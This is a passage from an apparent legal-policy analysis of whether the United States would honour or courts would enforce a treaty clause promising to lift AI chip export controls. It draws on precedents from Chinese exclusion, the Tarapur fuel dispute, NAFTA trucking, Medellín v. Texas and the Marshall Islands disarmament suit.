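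In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), also called *The Chinese Exclusion Case*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. The Court conceded that the Act violated both treaties but held that it prevailed under the later-in-time rule. It also rejected the contract argument, reasoning that the government holds the power to exclude foreigners in trust for the public and cannot bargain it away. The certificate was therefore only a licence, "revocable at any time, at its pleasure". When a treaty ends, people keep the property they acquired under it, but they can lose the benefit of a favourable law they hoped would continue. As in *Whitney*, the Court left any foreign complaint to diplomacy.

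This reasoning weakens the position of anyone holding a certificate under the model clause. A foreign company would own the chips it had already bought, but its expectation of buying more in 2033 would look much like Chae Chan Ping's expectation of returning to the United States. The case was about immigration, where courts defer to Congress unusually heavily, but the opinion lists the regulation of foreign commerce among the same sovereign powers.

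The ten-year suspension was due to end in 1892, but Congress continued the exclusion laws for another ten years. Two years later, China agreed to an absolute prohibition, with exceptions for some returning residents, in the *Convention between the United States of America and the Empire of China*. The convention was to last ten years from December 1894, and then ten more unless either side gave notice. The U.S. Congress (1902) extended the laws again with no end date, but only so far as they were consistent with treaty obligations.

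Jenks and Lauck report in *The Chinese Exclusion Law of 1904* that China refused to continue the treaty after 1904. In April 1904, before the treaty expired, Congress removed the exception for treaty obligations and continued the Chinese exclusion laws "without modification, limitation, or condition", according to a note in the U.S. Code (2011).

Facing deportation in 1905, Hong Wing argued that the exclusion laws had expired along with the treaty the previous December. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Hong Wing v. United States* (1906). It reasoned that the 1902 Act would already have kept exclusion in force for as long as the treaty lasted, so Congress must have passed the 1904 Act to continue it afterwards. The new Act also overrode any promises from 1868 or 1880 that the treaty's expiry might have revived. If an AI treaty expired before the chip controls were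 lifted, the controls could likewise stay in force.

In 1905 Chinese merchants organised a boycott of American goods. President Theodore Roosevelt recognised it as a response to unfair treatment but pressed the Chinese government to suppress it, and it collapsed after five months. Congress did not repeal the exclusion laws until December 1943, sixty-one years after it imposed what was supposed to be a ten-year restriction. By then China was an ally in the war, and Japanese propaganda was making good use of the laws. The U.S. State Department's *Repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Act, 1943* attributes the decision almost wholly to the war. The new quota admitted only about 105 Chinese immigrants a year.

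### Fuel for Tarapur

India agreed in 1963 to run a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, entirely on American fuel. The agreement, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), took effect that October and was to last thirty years. It provided that the US Atomic Energy Commission "will sell" India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and that India would buy it from nobody else. The station would have two American-built reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts.

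India also accepted safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to check that it used the fuel and equipment only for peaceful purposes. It put on record that it accepted safeguards on the equipment because the United States would be the station's only fuel supplier.

Under the agreement, American exports of equipment for Tarapur were subject to US laws and licence requirements. The article on fuel has no such qualification. It refers to a further contract for terms and delivery schedules, but India could reasonably read it as a firm promise of supply. The lack of a qualification did not protect India when Congress changed the licensing law.

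In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. The explosion was still a prime motive for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978. The Act gave other countries two years to put *all* their nuclear facilities under safeguards. After that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over export licensing, had to refuse fuel to any country that had not done so. The President could override a refusal by executive order, and Congress then had 60 days of continuous session to overturn the order.

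India would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. By June 1980 the NRC had rejected two applications to export about 38 tons of uranium to India, and Carter was expected to overrule it. Two Senate committees held hearings, published as the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Senator Abraham Ribicoff argued that if India got an exemption, other countries would have a right to ask for one. Senator John Glenn thought the United States would find it extremely difficult to refuse anyone else after such a shipment.

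Senator Charles Percy wondered whether breaking the agreement might make proliferation more likely. India held that if fuel deliveries stopped, it would be free to do as it liked with Tarapur's spent fuel. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the committees that the spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. He called it "a kind of hostage" and thought blackmail was not too strong a word. He added that the United States would lose its rights over the plutonium in 1993 anyway, when the agreement expired.

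India pressed its claim through diplomacy rather than in American courts. Carter approved the exports. The House voted to block them in September 1980, but both chambers had to disapprove, and the Senate narrowly declined to. The 1978 law remained an obstacle to later shipments. In 1982 the two governments arranged for France to supply the fuel instead, with India keeping Tarapur under safeguards. French fuel kept the station running until the agreement expired.

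The United States never really returned to carrying out its 1963 promise itself, but found another party to do so. Broader nuclear trade had to wait until December 2006, thirteen years after the Tarapur agreement ended, when President George W. Bush signed a law allowing the President to waive several statutory requirements for an agreement with India. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes this law.

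A partner to an AI agreement might find this more worrying than an open repudiation. Without having to repeal anything, Congress set a new condition for every country, left an agency to apply it, and could say that India had only to comply. Congress could do much the same to the model clause by requiring BIS to refuse chips to any country that would not open all its data centres to inspection, even if the treaty covered only some of them. The partner also could not rely on finding another supplier, as happened with Tarapur, because a substitute supplier of the most advanced chips would be much harder to find than one of reactor fuel.

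### Mexican trucks

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) promised to let Mexican trucking companies compete in the US border states from 1995 and throughout North America from 2000, according to *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) Implementation* (Frittelli, 2010). Until then, they generally had to hand over their loads near the border. The statute by which Congress approved NAFTA also gave other federal law priority over the agreement in a conflict, so Mexican carriers had a weak position in US courts from the beginning.

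When 1995 came, the United States kept the restrictions, citing the safety of Mexican trucks. Accounts differ on who was responsible. The International Trade Administration's *Foreign Retaliations*, a Commerce Department summary, says that the United States announced it would not lift them. The IISD's *Mexican truckers group launches NAFTA Chapter 11 dispute against the U.S* attributes the failure to legislation that extended the moratorium indefinitely. If the Commerce Department is right, the executive broke the promise before Congress did. A treaty partner should therefore not assume that a friendly administration will keep a promise when it falls due.

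Mexico turned to NAFTA's procedure for disputes between governments. A five-member arbitral panel unanimously found the United States in breach in its final report of 6 February 2001, *In the Matter of Cross-Border Trucking Services*. Among other things, the panel held that the United States had failed to treat Mexican investors and carriers as well as it treated others.

Congress responded with an appropriations act for the 2002 financial year that set 22 safety-related requirements to be met before the border could open, as Frittelli reports. Safety was a legitimate concern, but once Congress could add conditions after the due date, Mexico could not know when it had done enough. The word "certified" in the model clause would leave room for the same kind of added conditions unless the treaty fixed the test and named somebody other than BIS to apply it.

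American courts caused some of the delay. When the Bush administration moved to open the border in 2002, labour and environmental groups sued because officials had not fully studied the effect on air pollution. An appeals court set aside the rules the opening depended on, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2004.

In 2007 the two governments began a trial that allowed up to 100 Mexican carriers to deliver beyond the border zone. COHA's *U.S.-Mexico Trucking Dispute Rolls On* quotes a 2009 finding by the Congressional Research Service that the safety of Mexican trucks was "now comparable with U.S. trucks". Congress cut off the programme that year anyway.

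Mexico retaliated within days, raising tariffs on about 90 American products in March 2009, according to MHL News' *Mexican Truck Ban Sparks Trade War*. Heavy Duty Trucking (2009) valued the affected exports at $2.4 billion. The products had little to do with trucks and included frozen potatoes, pears and Christmas trees, so the cost fell on farmers and manufacturers who had no stake in keeping Mexican drivers out and who had their own representatives in Congress. On 17 March the NFTC (2009), an American trade association, urged Congress to honour its NAFTA commitments and warned of more retaliation if it did not.

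About 4,500 Mexican trucking companies, acting through their association, Canacar, also brought a claim for money against the United States under NAFTA's rules for investors. News reports put the claim at $6 billion, while UNCTAD's *CANACAR v. USA* lists $5.334 billion. The claim was later discontinued with no award.

The governments settled in July 2011, agreeing that the United States would start a new trial programme and Mexico would remove its tariffs in two steps, half on signature and the rest once the first Mexican carrier had permission to operate. Mexico lifted the last tariffs that October. In January 2015, fifteen years after the date set in NAFTA, the United States began accepting applications from all Mexican long-haul carriers.

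### Did outside pressure do what the courts could not?

The United States may seem to keep such promises only when another country retaliates or its own interests change. The trucking dispute is good evidence for the role of retaliation. Congress ended the trial in the same month that Mexico imposed its tariffs, and the settlement explicitly tied each side's concession to the other's. The Obama administration already wanted to restore the trial when the tariffs arrived, so Mexico did not have to persuade it. But Congress had just voted the other way, and the administration probably would not have won it over as quickly without pressure from potato growers angry about the tariffs.

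The tariffs also depended on the arbitration. Mexico waited eight years after the panel's ruling to impose them, and the ruling made it hard for Washington to call them unprovoked. This is another reason to want an arbitration clause.

Retaliation explains much less of the Chinese case. The 1905 boycott failed, but merchants ran it with only unofficial support from their government, so its failure is weak evidence of what a determined state could have achieved. The outcome was different in 1943 because the United States then wanted something from China. At Tarapur, India's leverage was the plutonium in the spent fuel, and American officials also had to consider their wider position in South Asia. These pressures were enough to get one approval past the Senate and to produce a French replacement, but not to restore the original bargain.

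Courts did help enforce the 1880 treaty. Between 1882 and 1888, federal judges in California relied on it to admit many Chinese residents whom customs officials had turned away. By the end of the decade, Chinese petitioners had filed more than 7,000 habeas corpus cases, which challenge unlawful detention, in a single federal district court. For the people admitted, this was real compliance with the treaty. It lasted until Congress changed the statute, roughly as one would expect under the later-in-time rule.

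These cases don't show how likely Congress is to break a promise. They are well known because the promises went wrong, and adding others, such as sanctions relief for Iran or the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, would not remove this bias. When the United States lifts a restriction on time, nobody sues and few people write histories of it. The political circumstances of the three cases also differed. Racial hostility drove Chinese exclusion, India had tested a nuclear device, and American truckers faced direct competition. With only three cases, we cannot separate the effect of the legal form from the effect of the politics.

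The United States has kept other promises to open its market, including one in NAFTA itself. It and Mexico removed their last tariffs on each other's goods under the agreement on 1 January 2008, as scheduled, while they were still arguing about trucks. A larger example is the international agreement on textiles and clothing, which Congress approved in 1994 as part of the deal creating the World Trade Organization. It gave importing countries until 1 January 2005, ten years in all, to phase out their quotas. The American textile industry opposed the change, and the United States kept quotas on most of the sensitive products until the final day, but it ended them on time.

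Within months, the United States had imposed new limits on several kinds of Chinese clothing. A special safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the World Trade Organization allowed these limits, so they did not breach the bargain. A government negotiating over chips should expect the United States to ask for a similar safeguard, and should try to put a time limit on it.

Tariffs and quotas are easier to remove than the barriers to trucks were. Once Congress has approved a schedule for removing them, customs officers stop charging the duty or counting shirts against the quota. Opening the border to trucks required an agency to write safety rules, inspect carriers and issue permits, and each step gave opponents another chance to attach a condition or cut off the money. Chip exports already require licences, so unless the law implementing the treaty removes the licence requirement itself,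 the model clause will resemble the trucking promise much more than the tariff schedule.

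## How Medellín v. Texas decides which treaty promises courts enforce

Federal judges enforced the treaty with China until 1888, and Congress had to pass a statute to stop them. If the model clause is non-self-executing, Congress would not need to pass anything to defeat it. BIS could keep refusing licences after 1 January 2032, and no US court would order it to stop. The leading case on how judges tell self-executing promises from non-self-executing ones is *Medellín v. Texas*, about a Mexican prisoner on death row. The distinction goes back to two disputes over land in Florida.

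### One treaty, two readings

When Spain ceded Florida to the United States in 1819, the two countries agreed to protect people who already held land granted by the Spanish king. In the English text, Spanish grants made before 24 January 1818 "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. The Supreme Court first interpreted those words in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). The land in that case lay west of the Perdido River. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) places this area at the centre of a particularly heated dispute over the boundaries of the Louisiana Purchase. An 1804 act of Congress had annulled Spanish grants there, and the plaintiffs argued that the treaty protected theirs.

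Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a treaty is ordinarily a contract between nations, which each government carries out by some further act. The US Constitution changes this by making treaties law of the land, so American courts must treat a treaty like a statute "whenever it operates of itself". But if a government has promised to perform a particular act, the legislature must carry out that promise before courts can apply the treaty. Marshall concluded that Congress was supposed to ratify and confirm the Spanish grants. He added that if the treaty had said the grants "are hereby confirmed", it would have repealed the conflicting acts of Congress. The plaintiffs lost, but they would have lost anyway because the Court also deferred to the political branches on where the border lay. The law review article *Treaties as Law of the Land* (Vázquez, 2008) therefore calls the ruling on self-execution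 an alternative holding.

Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), the Court reversed itself on the same article. Juan Percheman had received 2,000 acres in Spanish East Florida in 1815, and a federal land board had rejected his claim. Marshall considered the Spanish text of the treaty, which was equally authentic. In translation, it provided that the grants "shall *remain* ratified and confirmed", which left nothing for Congress to do. He now thought the English words could mean the same. He also reasoned that, under the law of nations, people normally kept their property when their territory changed hands, so the United States would have had no motive to insist on a further official act before these titles became valid.

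A treaty with China would presumably have an equally authentic Chinese text, which could likewise give the model clause a second meaning. Negotiators should state in both texts whether the controls end automatically on the date or only when someone acts to end them.

### How Medellín's case arose

In June 1993 Houston police arrested José Ernesto Medellín for the rape and murder of two teenage girls. He was a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since preschool, and he confessed within three hours. As with Angel Breard in Virginia, nobody told him that the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations entitled him to contact his consulate. A Texas court sentenced him to death. He first raised the convention after his trial and direct appeal, and the Texas courts ruled that he was too late. Their rule was not specific to treaty claims. Garcia (2008) notes in *Can the President Compel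 Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment* that such rules often bar late constitutional claims too.

Mexico took the matter to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), whose jurisdiction the United States had accepted by ratifying an Optional Protocol to the convention. In the *Avena* judgment of 31 March 2004, the ICJ held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín. It ruled that the United States owed each of them "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence, regardless of state rules on late claims, but could choose how to provide it.

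On 28 February 2005, President George W. Bush declared in a memorandum to the Attorney General that the United States would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later, his administration gave notice of withdrawal from the Optional Protocol. Medellín returned to the Texas courts with the judgment and the memorandum, but the state's highest criminal court held that neither was binding federal law. At the Supreme Court, the federal government argued on Medellín's side, and Ted Cruz, then Solicitor General of Texas, argued against him. The Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

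### The majority's steps

Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States under international law. The justices had to decide whether it was also domestic law that Texas courts had to apply. Because Congress had passed no implementing legislation, Medellín had to show that the treaties themselves made the judgment domestic law.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, reasoned that the Optional Protocol gave the ICJ power to hear disputes about the convention but did not oblige countries to obey its rulings. That duty came from Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. Roberts accepted the executive's view that these words were a promise of future action by the political branches. The drafters had not written "shall" or "must", and he compared their wording with the promise in *Foster*.

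Roberts then noted that if a state disobeys an ICJ judgment, Article 94 lets the other side go to the UN Security Council. The Council may act if it thinks action is necessary, but the United States has a veto there. Officials had told senators in 1945 that refusing to obey would turn a legal dispute into a political one. Roberts reasoned that if ICJ judgments took effect automatically in US courts, there would be nothing left to veto. He inferred that the President and the Senate had meant to keep the option of not complying.

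The ICJ's statute counted against Medellín because it admits only states as parties and makes judgments binding only between them. So did the executive's long-held view that these treaties create no law for domestic courts, since judges give the executive's reading of a treaty "great weight". Neither Medellín nor his supporters could identify one country that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its own courts, though the Optional Protocol had 47 parties and the convention 171. Roberts also worried that judges would have to obey an ICJ judgment even if they thought it wrong. Mexico had asked the ICJ to order the convictions annulled, and on Medellín's theory an American court could not have refused such an order.

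Roberts wrote that a treaty is self-executing if its terms reflect a decision by the President and the Senate to give it domestic effect, and that no special words are required. But he added that a President who wants that effect can ensure that the treaty contains language "plainly providing for domestic enforceability", so careful drafters will include such language.

Two of these steps are awkward for the model clause. The trucking dispute suggested that a treaty partner should insist on arbitration, but after *Medellín*, a treaty that offers only an international remedy gives judges a reason to think that domestic courts were meant to have no part. A drafter who wants both remedies should state that arbitration does not exclude a lawsuit. Judges also give weight to the executive's reading of a treaty. In 2032 government lawyers would be defending BIS, so that reading would come from the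 party accused of breaking the promise.

### Why the President's memorandum failed

The memorandum was a separate argument. Even if *Avena* was not law by itself, the government claimed, the President had made it law. Roberts tested this claim with three categories that Justice Robert Jackson had set out in 1952, when the Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills:

1. When Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised an action, presidential power is at its greatest.
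2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the President must rely on independent constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the silence of Congress may help.
3. When the President acts against the will of Congress, the action stands only if the Constitution gives the President exclusive power over the subject.

The government argued that the memorandum belonged in the first category because treaties requiring compliance with ICJ judgments must implicitly authorise the President to comply. Roberts placed it in the third because the Senate consents to a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it will not become domestic law by itself, and a President who turns it into domestic law on his own acts against that understanding. Congress's silence therefore could not support the President's claim of authority.

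Roberts also found no earlier presidential order to state courts that Congress had accepted by staying silent. After an ICJ judgment in favour of two Germans in 2001, the State Department only wrote letters encouraging state officials to consider the convention when deciding on clemency. In Breard's case, government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that federal officials could use "only persuasion" on Virginia.

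The government's other argument relied on the President's power to settle Americans' financial claims against foreign governments, which Presidents have used for more than 200 years with Congress's knowledge. But the government could not cite any earlier presidential order to state courts, let alone one requiring them to reopen final criminal judgments. Medellín separately cited the President's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but Roberts replied that *Avena* was not one of those laws.

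The decision left the President free to comply with *Avena* by other lawful means. After the ICJ fixed part of the maritime boundary with Canada in 1984, a federal agency complied by issuing a rule. BIS could carry out the model clause in the same way if ECRA gave it the power. A President who wanted to keep the promise would therefore be in a better position than Bush was, but an exporter could not use *Medellín* to force a reluctant President to act.

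### Stevens and Breyer

Justice John Paul Stevens supplied the sixth vote but thought the case closer than Roberts did, and he rejected any presumption against self-execution. He compared the Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" with clearer promises in two other treaties. Under an annex to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not ratified, decisions of a seabed tribunal are enforceable like judgments of a country's highest court. The parties to a 1951 plant protection treaty, by contrast, undertook to adopt legislation. Stevens thought the Charter's wording fell between these two and was most naturally read as a promise of later political action.

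Stevens urged Texas to comply anyway, because a hearing would be only a small burden on the state. The governor of Oklahoma had already commuted the death sentence of another prisoner covered by *Avena*. Stevens also suggested that Congress could make ICJ judgments enforceable after a waiting period, which would give the political branches time to intervene. Congress could use the same approach in legislation for an AI treaty.

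Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He thought Roberts was looking for language about self-execution that treaty drafters had no reason to include. In Britain, Parliament must almost always legislate before a treaty becomes domestic law, while Dutch law directly incorporates many treaties. Negotiators from such different systems agree on what each country must do and let each decide how to do it. Breyer therefore concluded that a treaty's silence about self-execution "proves nothing at all". He added that the Spanish text of the Charter contains a present obligation to perform, without the tentativeness Roberts found in "undertakes".

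Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that treaty provisions were self-executing, and found only two to the contrary, one of them *Foster*. He drew several practical questions from these cases. Does the provision concern private rights of a kind that courts usually handle, such as owning property or conducting a business? Does it set definite standards? Would enforcing it require a new cause of action or bring judges into conflict with the other branches? He concluded that judges were well suited to carry out the ICJ's order, because it called for hearings on whether a lack of consular help had harmed particular defendants.

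The model clause would get a mixed result under Breyer's approach. It sets a date and concerns trade, which both favor enforcement. *International Law at a Crossroads*, a history of treaty enforcement published by a Yale journal, lists the right to carry on a trade among four kinds of treaty right that the early Supreme Court readily enforced. But the early cases mostly protected foreigners already living or doing business in the United States. A court order to release advanced chips to a strategic rival would be much more likely to bring judges into conflict with the President.

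### The execution and the bills in Congress

In July 2008 members of the House introduced the Avena Case Implementation Act, which would have given the prisoners a way to get the review they were owed. On 16 July the ICJ ordered the United States to take "all measures necessary" to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others before they received that review. The Texas parole board unanimously refused to recommend clemency on 4 August, according to Amnesty International.

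The next day the Supreme Court voted five to four not to delay the execution. The majority thought Congress and the Texas legislature were too unlikely to act, since Congress had only introduced a bill in the four years since *Avena*. Stevens changed sides and dissented because he wanted to hear the executive's views first. Texas executed Medellín around 10 p.m., according to Amnesty International's *Mexican national executed in Texas* (2008). In January 2009 the ICJ held that the United States had breached its July order.

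The House bill died at the end of that Congress. Senator Patrick Leahy introduced another in 2011, shortly before Texas was due to execute Humberto Leal García, whom *Avena* also covered. The Supreme Court again voted five to four against a delay, Texas executed him, and Leahy's bill never became law. Unlike in the Chinese and Rhodesian cases, Congress had not chosen to break the treaty, and the President wanted to keep it. The United States broke it because nobody had arranged in advance for domestic law to carry it out. A treaty partner should therefore ask Congress to pass implementing legislation at the start, while the partner still has concessions to withhold.

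### The test courts use now

Under § 310 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth), published in 2018, courts should examine a provision's text and context, along with other treaty materials, for signs that the US treaty makers understood it to be directly enforceable in US courts. The two most important considerations are whether the provision is precise and obligatory enough for judges to apply, and whether it was designed to take effect immediately or only after further steps by the political branches. Whatever the treaty makers wanted, a provision cannot be self-executing if the Constitution requires a statute, as it does for spending public money. The Restatement adopts no general presumption for or against self-execution.

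Under this test, courts look to what the President and the Senate understood, so the Senate can largely settle whether a treaty is self-executing when it consents to it. In 1992, for example, it declared that the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights "are not self-executing". Since *Medellín*, the Senate has regularly included declarations on whether treaties are self-executing in its resolutions, often declaring that extradition and tax treaties are. Courts generally follow these declarations.

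Scholars disagree about whether courts should follow declarations that a treaty is not self-executing. Ramsey (2015), writing on a draft of the Restatement, argues that the unilateral preferences of US treaty makers cannot by themselves make a treaty unenforceable, because the Constitution says judges "shall be bound" by treaties. An essay in Just Security distinguishes five interpretations of these declarations. It classifies two as clearly constitutional, one as probably constitutional and two as probably unconstitutional, and puts the draft Restatement's interpretation in the last group. Vázquez defends the declarations as a legitimate way for the Senate to control a treaty's domestic effects, but warns that if treaties were presumed non-self-executing, a declaration that a treaty *is* self-executing would have a weaker legal basis.

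The model clause's legal effect could therefore change after signature even if its wording did not. The President could sign a clause that looked self-executing, and the Senate could then attach one sentence that prevented courts from enforcing it. The foreign partner should read the Senate's resolution before ratifying. It should also ask for the treaty itself to state the clause's domestic effect, a method the *Medellín* majority clearly accepted as valid.

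### Does the doctrine misread the Constitution?

Vázquez argues that courts should enforce a treaty in the same circumstances as a statute with similar content, unless the treaty clearly states that the legislature must act first, because the Supremacy Clause makes both treaties and statutes law. On his account, *Percheman* established this rule, and *Foster* is sound only if read in light of it. He thinks judges have misused the line in the *Head Money Cases* that treaties depend on the "interest and honour" of governments. In his view, the Court was describing treaties that Congress has overridden, not giving judges a reason to ignore those still in force.

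Vázquez tries to reconcile *Medellín* with this theory by reading the decision narrowly. On his reading, the ICJ had left the United States to choose how to comply, and judges should not make that political choice. If that was the reason for the decision, courts should still be able to enforce a promise that leaves no choice about how to comply. This reading would help the model clause, but Roberts relied so heavily on the wording of the Charter and the Security Council's role that lower courts have good reason to read his opinion more broadly.

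Sloss (2012), in *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, goes further and rejects the search for the treaty makers' intent. He separates two questions that courts usually merge: what a treaty requires of the United States, and which officials must carry it out. Judges answer the first, a question of international law, by interpreting the treaty. They should answer the second, a question of domestic law, from the Constitution and statutes. He argues that treaties almost never specify which officials must carry them out, so judges who search them for an answer end up inventing an intention.

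He places Curtis Bradley, Ernest Young and John Yoo in the opposing camp. Bradley defended *Medellín* in a 2008 article on what he calls treaty duality, the idea that a treaty is both a contract between countries and a possible source of domestic law. He argues that the Supremacy Clause does not settle when courts should enforce a treaty. In his view, courts can reasonably look to the intentions of the President and the Senate, because those two are accountable for the treaty at home and the other parties usually do not care which branch of the US government carries it out. Yoo relies more on the role of the House of Representatives, as defenders of the later-in-time rule do, and argues that treaties on subjects the Constitution gives to Congress, such as export controls, should generally need legislation.

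The critics' objection is much stronger for existing treaties than for one not yet written. Breyer's 29 cases are hard to reconcile with a rule that treaties must be explicit about domestic enforcement, and the intention that judges look for is often missing. But the negotiators of an AI agreement will know about *Medellín*, and if they want the clause to be enforceable, they can say so in the treaty. If they don't, a judge may reasonably suspect that at least one of them did not want it to be.

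### Three meanings of "non-self-executing"

"Non-self-executing" can mean three different things. On the strictest view, a non-self-executing provision is not domestic law at all. *Medellín* can support this view, because Roberts wrote that such a treaty does not by itself create "domestically enforceable federal law". But that phrase also fits a second view, that the provision is law which officials must obey but courts will not enforce. Sloss calls these the primary and remedial versions of the doctrine, and criticizes most writers for discussing remedies without first asking whether officials have a duty. On the third view, the provision is ordinary law but gives private people no right to bring a claim.

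| What "non-self-executing" means | Must BIS obey the clause under US law? | Can an exporter use it as a defence? | Can an exporter sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not domestic law | No | No | No |
| Law, but not for courts to enforce | Yes | No | No |
| Law, but with no private right to sue | Yes | Possibly | Only if another law allows the suit |

Suppose an exporter ships chips to a certified party without a licence in 2032 and the government prosecutes. Vázquez points out that a defendant does not need a cause of action, so on the third view the exporter could argue that the clause had ended the licence requirement. Few companies would want to test this argument, because a serious violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison. The second view might matter more in practice, because government lawyers who believed that the clause bound BIS under US law might advise it to comply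 even though nobody could sue it.

Making a provision self-executing does not fix the third defect, the lack of a private cause of action. In a footnote, Roberts cited a "background presumption" that even self-executing agreements generally do not create one. Vázquez considers the footnote a passing remark and thinks it should limit private suits under treaties no more than courts limit them under statutes. Who can sue is a separate problem, covered later.

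### Three wordings of the model clause

It is uncertain whether courts would enforce the original wording, under which the United States "*shall cease to restrict*" exports. An exporter would emphasise the mandatory "shall" and the fixed date. It would also compare the clause with the 1783 peace treaty, which promised that British creditors would meet "no lawful impediment" in collecting their debts. A duty to stop obstructing chip exporters looks quite similar, and the Supreme Court enforced the 1783 promise against a Virginia statute in 1796, although Congress had passed nothing to implement it.

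The government would cite *Foster* in reply, where the plaintiffs lost even though the treaty said "shall". The clause names only "the United States", not the branch or official who must end the restrictions. Congress would have time to legislate between ratification and 2032, which suggests that the parties expected it to. The clause also depends on a certificate from an unnamed body, so a judge might doubt that it is precise enough to enforce. Without a Senate statement supporting enforcement by the courts, the government would probably win.

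If the treaty instead says that the United States "undertakes to lift" its restrictions, the exporter would almost certainly lose. Article 94 also uses "undertakes", and lifting is something that somebody must do later. The two wordings could create the same duty between governments, so a foreign negotiator might accept the change as a matter of style.

The third version would read:

> From 1 January 2032, no licence shall be required to export AI chips to certified parties, and any exporter may sue to enforce this provision.

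This wording is much closer to Marshall's "are hereby confirmed". It changes exporters' legal position on a stated date without further action, and its second half shows that the parties expected courts to be involved. It should satisfy § 310 unless the Senate declares otherwise or a court decides that only a statute can change the rules on foreign commerce. The second risk is real because the House has insisted on legislating when treaties alter tariffs. Putting the same words in a statute that amends ECRA would be safer.

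Explicit words also make a treaty harder to approve, and a promise strong enough to enforce may not get 67 votes. A senator could vote for "undertakes to lift" while expecting a later Congress to have the final say, but the third version would let a chip company sue the government in 2032. Roberts thought explicit wording was a virtue, because senators ought to know what they are voting for.

### What Medellín leaves open

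*Medellín* concerned an ICJ judgment, and the justices did not decide whether the consular convention behind it was self-executing. An exporter relying on the model clause would have a more direct claim, because the promise would be in the treaty itself and would not depend on a foreign court's order that American judges could not review.

Roberts also stressed that Bush's memorandum intruded deeply on the states' power over criminal justice, and that local procedural rules normally govern how a treaty is carried out. Neither objection would apply to chip controls, because they are federal. No state could block compliance, and the President supervises the officials who would have to act.

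This does not necessarily make the model clause easier to enforce. Breyer cited research finding that American courts have historically enforced treaties mainly against the states. Medellín sought to enforce a treaty against a state, with the President's support, and lost. An exporter would need a court to enforce a treaty against the federal government, over the President's objection. The Supreme Court rejected the government's reading of the Geneva Conventions in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), but in that case Congress had referred to the law of war in a statute, which gave the justices a domestic law to enforce. The exporter would have only the treaty, as the plaintiff did in *Marshall Islands v. United States*, a later case about a promise of nuclear disarmament.

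## Two close precedents: the nuclear disarmament promise and later decisions under the ozone treaty

No court has ruled on a promise to end AI restrictions, but federal appeals courts have ruled for the US government in two cases about promises that resemble parts of the model clause. In one, a treaty partner tried to make the United States negotiate nuclear disarmament. In the other, an environmental group tried to enforce limits that governments had agreed on years after ratifying the ozone treaty. The ozone ruling is a good guide to how a court would treat the certificate in the model clause.

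### What the Marshall Islands asked for

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, which promised not to acquire any. Under Article VI, every party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. An AI agreement could work the same way, with some states accepting limits now in return for a promise by the United States to act later.

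The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States detonated 67 nuclear weapons, joined the treaty in 1995. In April 2014 it sued the United States in a federal court in California. It asked the court to declare what Article VI requires and that the United States was breaking it, and to order the government to take all necessary steps to comply within a year, including convening disarmament talks. The government accepted that the treaty binds the United States internationally and that a breach may lead to international remedies, but it denied that an American judge could order a remedy.

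Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit, *The Republic of the Marshall Islands v. The United States of America*, in February 2015. The Marshall Islands had claimed two injuries. White found the first, the continuing danger from nuclear weapons, too speculative and too widely shared to give one country standing. The second was the loss of what the treaty had promised the country. White was willing to assume that a treaty party can sue over such a loss, as a party to a contract can, but he could not think of an order that would repair it, because disarmament talks need the other nuclear powers and none of them was a party to the suit.

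White also held that the case raised a political question. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above him, had refused to enforce a statute that required the Secretary of State to start talks with other countries about protecting sea turtles. White thought a court could not order talks about nuclear weapons either.

### Three grounds on appeal

The Marshall Islands appealed and lost 3–0, according to the Arms Control Association's *Court Dismisses Marshall Island Case* (2017). Judge Margaret McKeown's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America* (2017), gave three grounds for the decision.

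McKeown began with self-execution. White had called it irrelevant when the plaintiff is a party to the treaty, but she thought it was the threshold question for any plaintiff, and she found almost every sign that Article VI was non-self-executing. Article VI uses "undertakes", like the article of the UN Charter at issue in *Medellín*. It does not specify when, where or how the parties should negotiate, or define "effective measures". Only the executive can negotiate with other countries, so a judge who enforced Article VI would be supervising nuclear diplomacy.

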